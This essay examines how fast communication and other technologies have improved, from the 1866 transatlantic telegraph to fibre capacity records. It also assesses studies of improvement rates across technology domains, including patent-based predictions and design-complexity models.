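The transatlantic cable that opened on 28 July 1866 carried six to eight words a minute. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used newspapers to measure the cable's effect on the cotton trade. In the year before the cable, the latest news from Liverpool was on average 10.03 working days old when it reached New York. For example, cotton prices rose in Liverpool on 30 September 1865, but New York did not react until 9 October, when a ship arrived with the news (LSE Business Review, *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph*, 2018).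 In the year after the cable opened, the average fell to 1.31 days. Some delay remained because clerks had to retransmit messages at several points along the way. Contemporaries noticed that news now crossed the Atlantic faster than goods. The average gap between the two cities' cotton prices fell by 35%, and Steinwender estimates the total gain at 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports.

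For a 140-character message, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts the 1858 cable as a discontinuity, a single advance equal to many years of progress at the previous rate. It represented 2,085 years of such progress, and the 1866 cable added another 1,335. These estimates are rough because AI Impacts did not thoroughly vet its data. They are large partly because ships had improved slowly, and the same jump would equal far fewer years of a faster trend.

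### The light-speed floor

London and New York are 5,570 km apart. Light in a vacuum covers that distance in 18.6 milliseconds, and no signal following the Earth's surface can be faster. The table compares this minimum with the time needed to send the Queen's 99 words.

| | Time for 99 words | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Steamship, 1865 | about 10 days | 46 million |
| First cable, 1858 | 16.5 hours | 3.2 million |
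| Second cable, 1866 (undersea part only) | 12–17 minutes | 40,000–53,000 |
| Fastest fibre-optic cable, 2015 | 29.5 milliseconds | 1.6 |

Messages now travel about 29 million times as fast as a steamship. They can become at most 1.6 times faster, because a message between opposite sides of the planet must take at least 67 milliseconds. Airliners still take about thirty times as long as the half-orbit minimum.

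Most of the remaining delay above the minimum comes from glass, in which light travels at only about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Radio waves travel through air at almost full speed. Financial traders have paid for chains of microwave towers between Chicago and New Jersey, which cut the round trip from about 13 milliseconds by fibre to little more than 8, within a few per cent of the minimum. Hollow-core fibre is nearly as fast because it guides light through air instead of glass. It used to lose too much light for long distances, but in 2025 researchers at Microsoft and the University of Southampton reported a loss of 0.091 decibels per kilometre. At that rate, about 12% of the light is left after 100 km, compared with about 1% in ordinary fibre. Such a fibre could save nearly 9 milliseconds each way across the Atlantic.

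Latency has not always improved. From the 1960s, telephone companies sent many overseas calls through satellites that kept pace with the Earth's rotation, nearly 36,000 km above the equator. A signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and down, about eight times as long as it takes to cross the Atlantic through the best cable today, and callers could hear the pause. The companies accepted the delay because they needed the capacity.

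Newer satellites, such as SpaceX's Starlink, orbit much lower, at around 550 km. In mid-2025 the company reported a median round trip of about 26 milliseconds for its American customers at busy times. Lasers between satellites also send light through a vacuum, where it travels faster than in glass. On a perfectly direct path, that would more than make up for the extra distance to orbit and back on routes longer than about 3,000 km, so satellites could in principle carry a signal from London to New York faster than a glass cable.

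Ordinary users wait longer than any of these figures. A round trip between London and New York over the public internet takes around 70 milliseconds, and opening a web page often requires several round trips as well as processing at each end. Better software and closer servers can still shorten that wait considerably.

### Capacity

Telegraph engineers began adding channels in the 1870s, first with one message in each direction on the same wire and then with two. Atlantic Cable's *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity* lists what long undersea cables could carry, mostly on the Atlantic, and its figures imply these improvement rates:

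| Period | Capacity at start and end | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1866–1928 | 7 to about 400 words a minute | 6.7% a year |
| 1956–1988 | 36 to 40,000 telephone channels | 24.5% a year |
| 1988–2001 | 280 million to 640 billion bits per second | 81% a year |
| 2001–2015 | 640 billion to 53 trillion bits per second | 37% a year |

The first telephone cable, in 1956, had amplifiers along the seabed. Optical fibre arrived in 1988, and engineers then learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own stream of data. The cable used here for 2001 had four pairs of fibres, with 16 colours in each pair and about 10 billion bits per second on each colour. Growth slowed after 2001, but the size of the slowdown is hard to measure. Another Atlantic system from 2001 could carry about 5 trillion bits per second, and measuring from that system gives growth of only 18% a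 year to 2015.

The 1866 cable carried about 3.5 bits per second, assuming roughly five bits per letter. Capacity then grew by about 23% a year until 2015. This is within the 19–37% a year that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee found for information technologies, as summarised in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport* (Amaya and Magee, 2008).

Wireless data rates grew slowly at first and then much faster. Amaya and Magee collected the highest data rate of each leading wireless system from 1895 onwards and fitted separate exponentials before and after 1979. Rates grew 5.3% a year in the first period and 67% a year in the second (growth constants of 0.052 and 0.512). Amaya and Magee attribute the change mainly to the cellular concept, which divides an area into small cells so that distant cells can reuse the same frequencies. By extrapolating, they expected wireless systems to reach 10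 billion bits per second around 2015. The main Wi-Fi standard of that time had a theoretical maximum of just under 7 billion, so the forecast was fairly good. They were less willing to extrapolate the data rate per square metre, because a cell smaller than a person has little use.

Fibre has limits too. In the simplest case, the most that a channel can carry without errors is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

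where C is capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies in use, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Doubling B doubles the capacity if S/N stays the same. But when the signal is already strong, doubling its strength adds only about one bit per second for each unit of frequency, and very bright light distorts its own signal in glass. Engineers therefore look for more frequencies or more paths.

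Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) has done both. In June 2026 it announced a record of 450 trillion bits per second over fibre already in the ground in London, using the widest range of frequencies anyone had sent through a fibre (NICT, *World Record*, 2026). The record had been 402 trillion in June 2024 and 430 trillion in November 2025 (NICT, 2025), so it rose only 12% in two years. Adding paths increases capacity much more. NICT's *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance* (2025) describes a fibre no thicker than usual with 19 light-carrying cores that together carried 1,020 trillion bits per second over 1,808 km.

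Long-distance results are a better guide to what undersea cables might carry. *Growth in the “New Economy”* mentions a commercial system from 2000 that sent 560 billion bits per second through one fibre over 3,600 km. In March 2026, OFC's *Researchers send 100 Tb/s of data over 2,000 km* reported more than 100 trillion bits per second. That is growth of about 22% a year, or 19% after allowing for the shorter distance. Even the lower rate is a little too high, because it compares a product on sale with a research demonstration. Fibre capacity is still growing far faster than airliner speeds ever did, but much more slowly than in the 1990s.

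### Price and the number of people reached

A message on the 1866 cable cost $10 a word, with a ten-word minimum. PBS puts the minimum charge at ten weeks' pay for a skilled workman. Only about 50 messages a day crossed at first, and about 90% of the early traffic came from businesses, which used codes to pack whole sentences into single words. In 1867 the cable was running at 5% of capacity, so its owners halved the price. Traffic more than doubled, raising revenue from $2,500 to $2,800 a day, but most people still could not afford a telegram to Europe.

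Domestic telegram prices fell more gradually. Fessenden (2018), in *The Great Telegraph Breakthrough of 1866*, reports that the average American price fell from $1.09 to $0.30 by 1900, or about 3.7% a year if the decline began in 1866. Even then, a telegram cost more than an hour's average wage. Western Union, which handled at least 90% of the business in each state, kept 30 to 40 cents of every dollar of revenue, so prices fell less than the technology allowed.

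Telephone calls also went from a luxury to a habit. A three-minute call between New York and London cost about $245 in 1930 and $3.32 in 1990, both in 1990 dollars, a fall of 6.9% a year. Delay on the line hardly mattered in that period, except on satellite calls. The price of bulk data has fallen much faster. In the United States, a connection carrying one million bits per second to the rest of the internet cost about $1,200 a month in 1998 and $1.57 in 2013, a fall of 36% a year.

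About 6 billion people used the internet in 2025, up from roughly 1 billion in 2005. That growth of 9.4% a year can't continue for long because most of the world is already online, so the number of users will soon level off, as latency has. Most people, however, got access to fast messages more than a century after governments and cotton merchants did.

### The telegraph against the internet

Ha-Joon Chang, an economist then at Cambridge, argued in *23 Things They Don't Tell You About Capitalism* (2010) that the telegraph was a bigger advance in communication than the internet. The telegraph cut the time to send a message across the Atlantic from two weeks to a few minutes, a factor of about 2,500, whereas the internet cut the time to send 300 words from ten seconds by fax to perhaps two seconds, a factor of five. Prospect's *Capitalism in question* (2010) quotes both comparisons.

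The first factor is too high, although Chang's point holds for short messages even with smaller numbers. In an interview published in the NZ Herald, Chang said the time fell from two or three weeks to 20 or 30 minutes and called this a 2,000- to 3,000-fold change, but those times give a factor of about 700 to 1,500. His 300-word message would have occupied the 1866 cable for 38 to 50 minutes, roughly 300 to 400 times as fast as a ten-day steamship. For the cotton news that Steinwender measured, the first year's gain was about eightfold, although the newspaper data are in whole days and can't show a much larger one. Hoag (2006), in *The Atlantic Telegraph Cable and Capital Market Information Flows*, found that the lag between share prices in London and New York fell from ten days to zero.

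His result depends on the message being short. The time to deliver any message is approximately

T = latency + size ÷ capacity

For a 300-word message, the telegraph's great advantage was in the first term, and fax left little for the internet to improve in either term. For a film of 5 billion bytes, the second term, the time spent sending the data, makes up nearly all of the total. A late-model fax machine, at 14,400 bits per second, would need 32 days to send the film, while a connection of 100 million bits per second needs less than seven minutes. The connection is about 7,000 times faster, a larger factor than Chang gave for the telegraph.

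The telegraph was slow at sending large volumes of text. If a mail steamer carried 50,000 letters of 300 words each, the 1866 cable would have taken about four years to transmit them, so the ship was far quicker for bulk correspondence. Laakso points out that merchants still needed the mail after the telegraph arrived because it carried the physical documents their trade depended on.

In a reply to Chang, the Adam Smith Institute's *23 Things We're Telling You About Capitalism IV* objects that email can reach 5,000 people at once and that some businesses couldn't exist without sending files and graphics. Cost strengthens the objection, since Chang's 300 words would have cost $3,000 to send by cable at the opening price. But the reply accepts his broader claim that household appliances such as the washing machine had so far changed the world more than the internet. The two claims are separate,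 because a 7,000-fold gain in sending films might not matter more to people than a few hours a week freed from laundry.

John Platt, an American physicist, claimed in 1965 that communication had already reached a plateau. The delay on a short message has fallen very little since then, but most of the growth in volume came later. As capacity rises, latency, the time a signal takes to travel, becomes more important. On a transatlantic line with a capacity of a billion bits per second and a latency of 29.5 milliseconds, transmitting a file of 3.7 million bytes, about the size of a photograph, takes as long as the latency itself. For any smaller file, even unlimited capacity would cut the delivery time by less than half. At a hundred times the capacity, the same would be true of files up to 370 million bytes. Further growth in capacity will therefore speed up each message less and less, though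 it will let many more people send large ones at once.

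## Do technologies improve at lastingly different rates?

Since the late 1800s, machines that store, send and process information have improved several times as fast as machines that store, send and process energy. This gap has been much more dependable than the rate of a single technology. Integrated circuits, batteries and aircraft have all changed pace, and a straight line on a logarithmic chart can fit a technology's record well even when its pace has changed a lot.

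### Gains per working lifetime

Lienhard, who compared the records for land and air speed, wanted to know whether the pace of improvement had itself changed. He measured progress over thirty years, roughly an engineer's productive career. He thought that people came to expect a certain gain from a device in a generation and would neither demand nor absorb more. If a performance measure grows n-fold in thirty years, its growth constant is

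k = ln(n)/30

He chose measures that engineers had worked hard to raise and that were limited only by the engineers' ingenuity. He left out bridge spans and building heights because he doubted that anyone was strongly motivated to increase size for its own sake. The table lists all fourteen of his series, from shortest to longest, with yearly rates calculated from his thirty-year gains.

| Technology and measure | Years covered | Gain in 30 years | Yearly rate |
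|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits, components per circuit | 1959–1976 | 2 billion-fold | 104% |
| Computers, bits per addition time | 1945–1970 | 1 trillion-fold | 151% |
| Particle accelerators, energy | 1930–1960 | 100,000-fold | 47% |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–1957 | 807-fold | 25% |
| Radio, broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 18,500-fold | 39% |
| Refrigeration, inverse of temperature | 1860–1936 | 21.5-fold | 11% |
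| Incandescent lamps, light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4-fold | 6% |
| Aircraft, speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1-fold | 8% |
| Diving vehicles, depth | 1865–1960 | 3.5-fold | 4% |
| Steam power, efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5-fold | 3% |
| Drilled wells, depth | 1841–1962 | 2.5-fold | 3% |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86-fold | 2% |
| Human flight, height | 1792–1961 | 2.6-fold | 3% |
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95-fold | 2% |

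Lienhard concluded that a technology keeps improving at the same rate once serious development begins, and that newer technologies start at faster rates. His best evidence for a constant rate is the mechanical clock. Its error fell from perhaps half an hour a day in the fourteenth century to 0.015 seconds a day in 1904, at a fairly even pace. Land speed also kept rising at its earlier rate after aircraft became faster than land vehicles.

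To show that newer technologies start faster, he plotted the time each one took to improve by a factor of e (about 2.72) against the year it began. That time stayed at around forty years until the 1830s and then shrank:

T = 40·exp(−(s − 1832)/35.8)

In this formula, s is the year the technology began and T is the time in years. Lienhard linked the change to the rise of organised research. For a device invented in 1979, the formula gives a T of about eight months, which he calculated as a 5-million-fold gain every decade.

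Technologies from around that time have improved far more slowly than Lienhard's formula predicts. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) includes five series that begin between 1980 and 1991. At the measured rates, ten years brought a 670-fold gain in optical fibre, about 115-fold in magnetic resonance imaging, 43-fold in industrial 3D printing, 15-fold in optical discs and 5-fold in camera sensitivity. The first data point in a series isn't the date of invention, but even for a technology begun in 1970, the formula gives a gain of more than 100,000-fold in a decade.

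Genome sequencing did match his forecast for a few years. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $9 million in mid-2007 to about $10,000 in mid-2011, or by a factor of e every seven months. This rapid fall came when a new generation of machines replaced the old method. From 2001 to 2022, the cost took about 21 months on average to fall by the same factor.

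The extrapolation probably failed partly because of how technologies got into the sample. In Lienhard's table, technologies with shorter data series almost always improve faster, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the series end between 1957 and 1976, so a short series nearly always belongs to a young technology. These fourteen cases therefore can't separate the effect of youth from the effect of having little data.

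Fast technologies could be over-represented among short data series because slow ones take so long to show a trend. At 2% a year, a technology improves only 1.8-fold in thirty years, and few people would think to chart such slow progress. Magee makes a related point about Gordon Moore, who had seen a tenfold change in about three and a half years when he made his prediction. Someone working on batteries or turbines would have needed a career of about forty years to see as much.

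Triulzi and Magee's larger collection of thirty series allows a rough check of whether newer technologies improve faster. Nineteen of the series begin in 1968 or later. Ten have a k of 0.27 or more, and the other nine, which include solar cells, wind turbines and hybrid corn, have 0.16 or less. Some of these nine are old technologies with recent data, but solar cells date only from 1954. By Lienhard's formula their performance should have more than doubled every year, but the watts of solar capacity that a dollar buys grew by 10% a year. Lienhard was right that the fastest technologies of his time were new, but not all new technologies improved quickly.

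His claim that each technology keeps its rate is hard to test, because he had an explanation for every exception. When the efficiency of steam power flattened after about 1850, he called the technology "complete". Balloonists raised the height record from 84 to 9,000 feet in seven weeks in 1783, then made little progress until the 1920s, which he attributed to a physical limit. These judgements are reasonable, but he made them after progress had slowed, and a forecaster would need to make them beforehand.

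Integrated circuits are a clearer exception. In Lienhard's series, the number of components doubled about every year up to 1976. In Triulzi and Magee's series for processors, which runs from 1972 to 2006, the number of transistors grew by 44% a year, or doubled about every two years. The growth constant had halved, although the technology was neither complete nor replaced.

### A century of information and energy

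Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, avoided some of these problems by following functions instead of devices. They asked how well people could store, move or transform energy, whatever machine was best at the time, and compared the results with their 2006 study of information. A calculator transforms information, for example, and an engine transforms energy. Most of the series cover more than a hundred years. Koh and Magee took the best values for each period and fitted exponential curves, which gave these yearly rates:

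| Function | Information | Information per dollar | Energy | Energy per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | 20.8% | 26.2% | 2.8–3.7% | 3.1% |
| Moving | 18.9% | 19.1% | 13.2% | 4.3% |
| Transforming | 36.8% | 30.9% | 4.6–5.3% | 6.4% |

Information technology improved faster than energy technology in every comparison. Records for both go back to the nineteenth century, and Koh and Magee argue that this tends to rule out the popular explanation that energy technology improved more slowly because it is older and closer to its limits.

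Energy comes closest to information in the row for moving, but its rate depends heavily on the measure used. The 13.2% is for power multiplied by distance, which rises whenever a company builds a larger or longer line. Dividing by construction cost lowers energy's rate to 4.3%, while the rate for information hardly changes. Koh and Magee warn that their cost figures for power lines are unreliable, but they believe the slower growth is real.

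Of the fourteen measures in the two studies, only engine power per dollar showed a clear sign of levelling off. It rose very little after about 1945. Koh and Magee suggest that engines had to become cleaner, quieter and more efficient, which added to their cost. If so, engines kept improving in ways that watts per dollar doesn't measure. Nearly every long series has this problem, because what people want from a machine changes while the measure stays the same.

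A good fit over a century can also hide large changes in the rate. Koh and Magee found that the energy a kilogram of battery can store grew by 2.8% a year from 1884 to 2005. Triulzi and Magee put its growth between 1970 and 2004 at about 7% a year (k = 0.07). The two figures imply growth of only about 1% a year before 1970. Growth sped up because of newer chemistries such as lithium-ion.

Computing is the most disputed case. Koh and Magee fitted a single rate of 36.8% a year to calculations per second from 1890 to 2004, a period that starts with mechanical calculators. In 2007 the Yale economist William Nordhaus studied a similar span and found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, after which computing power grew much faster. In 2011 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues re-examined Koh and Magee's six information series. They rejected a constant exponential rate in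 all six and found the data consistent with doubling times that had shortened.

These findings conflict with the idea that information technology as a whole has one fixed rate. They fit better with each technology having its own rate, because the shift from gears to electronics could raise the rate for computing even if each kind of machine improved steadily. Communication has a similar history. Koh and Magee put the growth of bandwidth at 19% a year since 1850, but by Triulzi and Magee's measures electrical cables improved by 15% a year and optical fibre by 92%. A forecaster who extends the rate of today's technology assumes that no faster one will replace it. Extending the rate of the whole function avoids that assumption and in effect extrapolates an envelope curve.

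### Thirty measured domains

Magee and colleagues went into more detail, measuring 28 separate technology domains. Permanent magnets and hybrid corn later brought the total to thirty. For each domain the researchers collected performance figures, kept only the record-breaking ones, and fitted a straight line to their logarithms. Where a series was long enough they used only the figures after 1976, to match the period covered by their patent data. These are Triulzi and Magee's results for fourteen domains:

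| Domain | Measure | Years of data | Data points | k | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Communication** | | | | | |
| Optical fibre | bits per second × km, per dollar | 1988–2002 | 13 | 0.651 | 92% |
| Wireless | bits per second | 1970–2009 | 15 | 0.504 | 66% |
| Electrical cable | bits per second, per dollar | 1858–1983 | 10 | 0.143 | 15% |
| **Computing** | | | | | |
| Memory chips | transistors per chip | 1959–2007 | 20 | 0.432 | 54% |
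| Processors | transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 12 | 0.363 | 44% |
| Computers | calculations per second | 1943–2007 | 19 | 0.330 | 39% |
| Magnetic storage | bits per cubic centimetre | 1970–2003 | 23 | 0.319 | 38% |
| **Energy** | | | | | |
| Power lines | watts × km | 1889–1983 | 10 | 0.149 | 16% |
| Solar cells | watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 35 | 0.095 | 10% |
| Wind turbines | watts per dollar | 1970–2011 | 8 | 0.092 | 10% |
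| Batteries | watt-hours per kg | 1970–2004 | 13 | 0.070 | 7% |
| Combustion engines | watts per kg | 1896–2002 | 24 | 0.057 | 6% |
| Electric motors | watts per kg | 1881–1993 | 11 | 0.031 | 3% |
| **Transport** | | | | | |
| Airliners | passengers × miles per hour | 1926–1975 | 12 | 0.122 | 13% |

Published accounts usually quote the exponential growth rate, k, as if it were the yearly percentage gain, so the 65% a year often given for optical fibre is really a gain of 92% a year. At that rate, optical fibre doubled its performance every 13 months, while electric motors took 22 years.

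Magee and colleagues report that a straight line fitted all 28 domains well, though none perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for) above 0.7. But R² is a weak test of whether a rate has stayed constant, because any series that keeps rising will have a high R². If a technology's k drops from 0.4 to 0.1 halfway through a twenty-year series, its progress has slowed by three quarters, yet a single straight line through the series still has an R² of 0.92. Several domains in the table have an R² no higher than that, including computers at 0.90 and wireless at 0.86.

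The rapid improvement in airliners didn't last. Their speed multiplied by the number of passengers grew by 13% a year until 1975, when the series stops. The first Boeing 747s, in 1970, carried roughly 370 people. The Airbus A380, the largest airliner ever built, entered service in 2007 with roughly 500 seats and about the same speed, which is an increase of less than 1% a year. The 13% rate in the table was therefore decades out of date when Triulzi and Magee published it.

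The measures also combine different numbers of factors, which affects the comparison. MIT News reports that Magee at first worked case by case, choosing the measures that best represented each domain. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, explain that a measure should include the factors that affect a decision to buy. That is sensible for any one product, but it leaves some domains with more factors than others. The measure for solar cells is just watts per dollar, while the measure for 3D printing multiplies printing speed by the volume a machine can build, then divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost. If each of the five 3D printing factors improved by 7% a year, the combined measure would improve by 40% a year.

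Measures that combine several quantities can't explain the whole gap between information and energy. The wireless figure is just bits per second and the processor figure is transistors per chip, yet both improved many times faster than the power of a motor per kilogram. But the exact ranking of domains depends on the choice of measure. Lienhard's figure for computers was 151% a year, against 39% in the table. The two figures cover different dates, but much of the difference probably comes from his measure, bits divided by the time for one addition, which seems to combine the size of a computer's memory with its speed.

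There is also a selection problem, because researchers can only use series that exist. Triulzi and Magee say the data came from a search for long, credible records in as many technologies as possible, and people are more likely to keep such records for a technology that is visibly improving. Koh and Magee had more trouble finding data on energy than on information, and they suggest this is because nobody needs to track slow change as carefully. Abandoned technologies are probably missing too. The average of the thirty domains is therefore a poor guide to technology in general, but the selection problem doesn't undermine the comparison between computers and motors, since both have long records.

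### Predictions for 1,757 domains

The thirty measured domains cover less than 15% of US patents. Singh and colleagues tried to cover the rest by predicting an improvement rate for almost every technology from its patents alone.

The researchers began by dividing the patents into domains. Examiners had classified each patent under both an American and an international system, so the researchers took every pair of classes, one from each system, and found the patents that belonged to both. For instance, more than 20,000 patents were in both the American class for internal-combustion engines and the international class for combustion engines. The researchers discarded overlaps that were no larger than chance would produce or that had fewer than 100 patents. This left 1,757 domains, which contain 97% of the roughly 5 million patents that the US granted between 1976 and mid-2015.

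Next they measured how central each patent was. Patents cite earlier patents, so citations form chains from old inventions to new ones, and a central patent lies on many of these chains. A patent's age and local citation habits distort the raw scores. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the citations a thousand times, keeping the number and age of each patent's citations the same, and compared each patent's real score with its shuffled scores. They then ranked each patent against others from the same year on a scale from 0 to 1.

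The last step was to link centrality to improvement. Using the thirty measured domains, the researchers fitted the equation

k = c·exp(a + bX)

where X is the average centrality of a domain's patents, a and b come from the fit, and c corrects for having worked in logarithms. They could then put in X for any other domain and read off a predicted k. A domain with central patents tends to improve quickly, possibly because it draws on advances made elsewhere.

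MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives the published predictions, which range from 2% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for software systems that exchange information across several channels. More than 80% of the domains have predicted rates below 25%. An earlier version, from 2020, had a slightly different range, with network management as the fastest-improving domain. The number of patents in a domain had almost no bearing on its predicted rate.

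All these figures for the 1,757 domains are predictions based on about thirty measured ones. Singh and colleagues acknowledged this in the title of the 2021 journal version by replacing "estimates" with "predictions".

The method has predictive power. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee developed it in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (2020) by repeatedly fitting the equation to a random half of the domains and testing it on the other half. They found that centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in rates.

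The errors for single domains are still large. Triulzi and Magee list a patent-based estimate beside each measured rate, and 21 of the 30 estimates are within a factor of two. Optical fibre has a measured k of 0.651 and an estimate of 0.375, while permanent magnets have a measured k of 0.048 and an estimate of 0.179. The researchers fitted the equation to these same domains, so the errors elsewhere may well be larger. A prediction of 10% a year is therefore compatible with a true rate of 5% or 20%, which over thirty years would produce a 4-fold or a 240-fold gain. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the method, as they have applied for a patent on it and founded a company, TechNext, to develop it.

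If the predictions are roughly right on average, the thirty measured domains are unrepresentative. Twelve of them, or 40%, have a k above 0.25, about twice the share among the 1,757. Technologies with good records seem to improve faster than most, as the selection problem would suggest.

Patents can also change for reasons unrelated to how fast a technology improves. Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, could check this unusually well because corn patents report the yield of the variety they protect and American states run field tests. Yields had risen by 1.2% to 2.4% a year. A prediction of 1.5% a year based on patents agreed with the field tests, but only when the researchers left out patents filed from 2008 onwards, when patenting practice changed.

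The predictions are highest, and hardest to check, for software. All twenty of the fastest domains in the 2020 version involve software, and Singh and colleagues note that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance in that field over long periods. Patents are also a poor record of it. Benson and Magee acknowledge that patents miss inventions that firms keep secret and discoveries that aren't legally patentable. Software has many of both, and programmers release much of their best work as open-source code.

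Predictions this high are also far outside the range of the equation's data. The fastest measured domain has a k of 0.651, while a prediction of 216% means a k of 2.16, or a nearly ninefold gain every year. Only one of the thirty measured domains, electronic computation, has a patent-based estimate above 0.651. That estimate is 1.02, about three times the measured k of 0.33, and the method may exaggerate software's rate in the same way.

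## Why do some technologies improve faster than others?

If Koh and Magee are right, age doesn't explain why information technologies have improved faster than energy technologies. Most of the other explanations concern the design of the machines, namely how much changing one part disturbs the rest and how much changing a machine's size improves its performance. Another is that costs fall fastest where production grows fastest. All of these explanations fit the broad gap in improvement rates between communication and transport, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

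### Changes that disturb other parts

Engineers can rarely change one part of a machine and leave the rest alone. A heavier aircraft engine needs a stronger wing, which adds weight and calls for more thrust. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple model of how such connections slow progress. A design has n components, each with its own cost, and changing one component alters the costs of d components, counting itself. A component can be a physical part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Innovation proceeds by trial and error:

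1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components whose costs change with it.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the change if their total cost is lower. Otherwise, return to the old design.

Suppose that d is 1 and that new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, the chance of drawing a lower one is also c, and a successful draw halves the cost on average. Successes therefore get rarer as the cost falls, and the cost ends up roughly proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts so far.

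When d is larger, the new costs have to be low together. If every cost has already halved, the chance of beating the current total is only (1/2)^d of what it was, which is a half for one component but an eighth for three. After many attempts, the cost follows

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. It equals 1 in the example above, and with that value the effect of connections is large:

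| Components affected by a change (d) | Fall in cost when total attempts double | Increase in total attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 8-fold |
| 6 | 11% | 64-fold |

The number of components, n, does not appear in the exponent. A machine with a million independent parts takes longer to get going than one with ten, but in the long run it improves at the same rate.

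In real designs, some parts have more connections than others. The component that is hardest to improve eventually dominates the total cost and determines how fast the whole machine improves. If there is only one such component, the cost stays flat for long periods and then drops sharply. If several components are equally hard to improve, their chance improvements average out and the cost falls more steadily.

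The model predicts slow progress in transport, because the weight, strength and power of a vehicle's parts depend on one another. It predicts faster progress in communication, where an operator can often replace the equipment at each end of a cable without touching the cable. McNerney and colleagues checked their formula only against simulations. They proposed comparing the cost histories of real technologies with engineers' charts of which parts affect which, but γ is hard to measure separately. The model also assumes blind search, which a good designer should outperform.

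### A shared stock of ideas

This model relates cost to the number of attempts, so it gives a yearly rate only if we know how quickly attempts accumulate. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, filled this gap by assuming that inventors combine existing ideas. In each time step, every idea in a common stock gets one chance to pair with another, and each pair yields a new idea with probability P. A stock of N ideas makes N/2 pairs, so it grows to N(1 + P/2). Repeating this step gives exponential growth, with the constant

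K = ln(1 + P/2)

If P is 0.25, K is 0.118. Growth can't continue this way forever if each combination may use a basic idea only once. Ten basic ideas then allow at most 1,023 combinations, so the stock follows an S-curve. Scientific discoveries let growth continue by supplying new basic ideas, each of which roughly doubles the maximum number of combinations. In simulations that began with five basic ideas and added new ones slowly, the stock repeatedly stalled, and K averaged only 0.04 to 0.055.

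All domains draw on the same stock, but they differ in how much they gain from it. Basnet and Magee's final expression is

K_J = A_J × (1/d_J) × K

K_J is the growth constant of domain J, which is the k that Magee and colleagues measured. K is the growth constant of the stock of ideas, and d_J is the average number of components that a change affects. The scaling exponent, A_J, describes how strongly performance responds to a design variable s, such as size. If performance is proportional to s^A, a 1% change in s changes performance by about A%. A is treated as positive whether a smaller or larger s is better. With K at 0.118, a domain with A = 1 and d = 3 would have a K_J of 0.039, and one with A = 3 and d = 1 would have 0.354. These are close to the measured values for electric motors and processors, respectively, although nobody knows the true value of K.

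In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), the same two researchers used patents to test the role of d. They counted six words in about 100 of the most-cited patents in each of 27 domains: prevent, undesirable, requirement, fail, disadvantage and overcome. A close reading of 60 patents had suggested that these words usually signal one part or function interfering with another. One patent, for example, describes a capacitor that needs a tight seal to prevent its liquid from leaking onto neighbouring components. The counts ranged from 91 per 100,000 words for CT scanners to 270 for aircraft. Domains with lower counts tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the count was 0.56, so the inverse count accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates.

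The counts alone explain only part of why optical fibre improves faster than aircraft. Aircraft have a count of 270 and fibre has a count of 121, so if the counts are proportional to d and both domains have the same A, fibre should improve 2.2 times as fast. The measured growth constants are 0.65 for fibre and 0.12 for aircraft, a ratio of 5.4. A would have to be about 2.4 times as large for fibre to account for the difference, but Basnet and Magee did not measure A for either domain. Electrical communication cables fit worse, because their count of 195 is well below that of aircraft, yet their growth constant is only 0.10.

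The test has other weaknesses. Basnet and Magee left out genome sequencing because its patents are full of chemical formulas, which distort the word count. That is reasonable, but including it lowers the correlation to 0.43. Patent lawyers in some fields may also write more about failures and disadvantages. Because A and d are constants, the model implies that a domain's rate stays the same as long as the stock of ideas grows steadily. It doesn't explain why batteries began improving faster after 1970, or why growth in transistor counts slowed from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years.

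Basnet and Magee also expected domains that improve faster to have noisier records, because A/d multiplies both the growth in the supply of ideas and its random variation. Farmer and Lafond found this pattern, although many other models would also produce it.

### Machines that carry power

Daniel Whitney, an engineer at MIT, offered a physical reason why the parts of a vehicle affect one another more than the parts of a chip do. His sponsors at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had urged his group to design mechanical products the way chipmakers design chips. In *Physical Limits to Modularity*, Whitney (2002) argues that this is impossible for machines that carry a lot of power. He estimates that about 300 people could bring a microprocessor with 3 million parts into production in three years (900 person-years), while an aircraft with as many parts might take 5,000 people five years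 (25,000 person-years).

One reason is that side effects in a powerful machine can be nearly as powerful as its main function. The rotor of a jet engine needs to be balanced to within about 0.01%, or it will destroy itself. Mechanical designers therefore spend much of their time on vibration, heat, fatigue and corrosion. A chip running at 5 volts, by contrast, can treat anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as a zero, so the next switch removes small disturbances.

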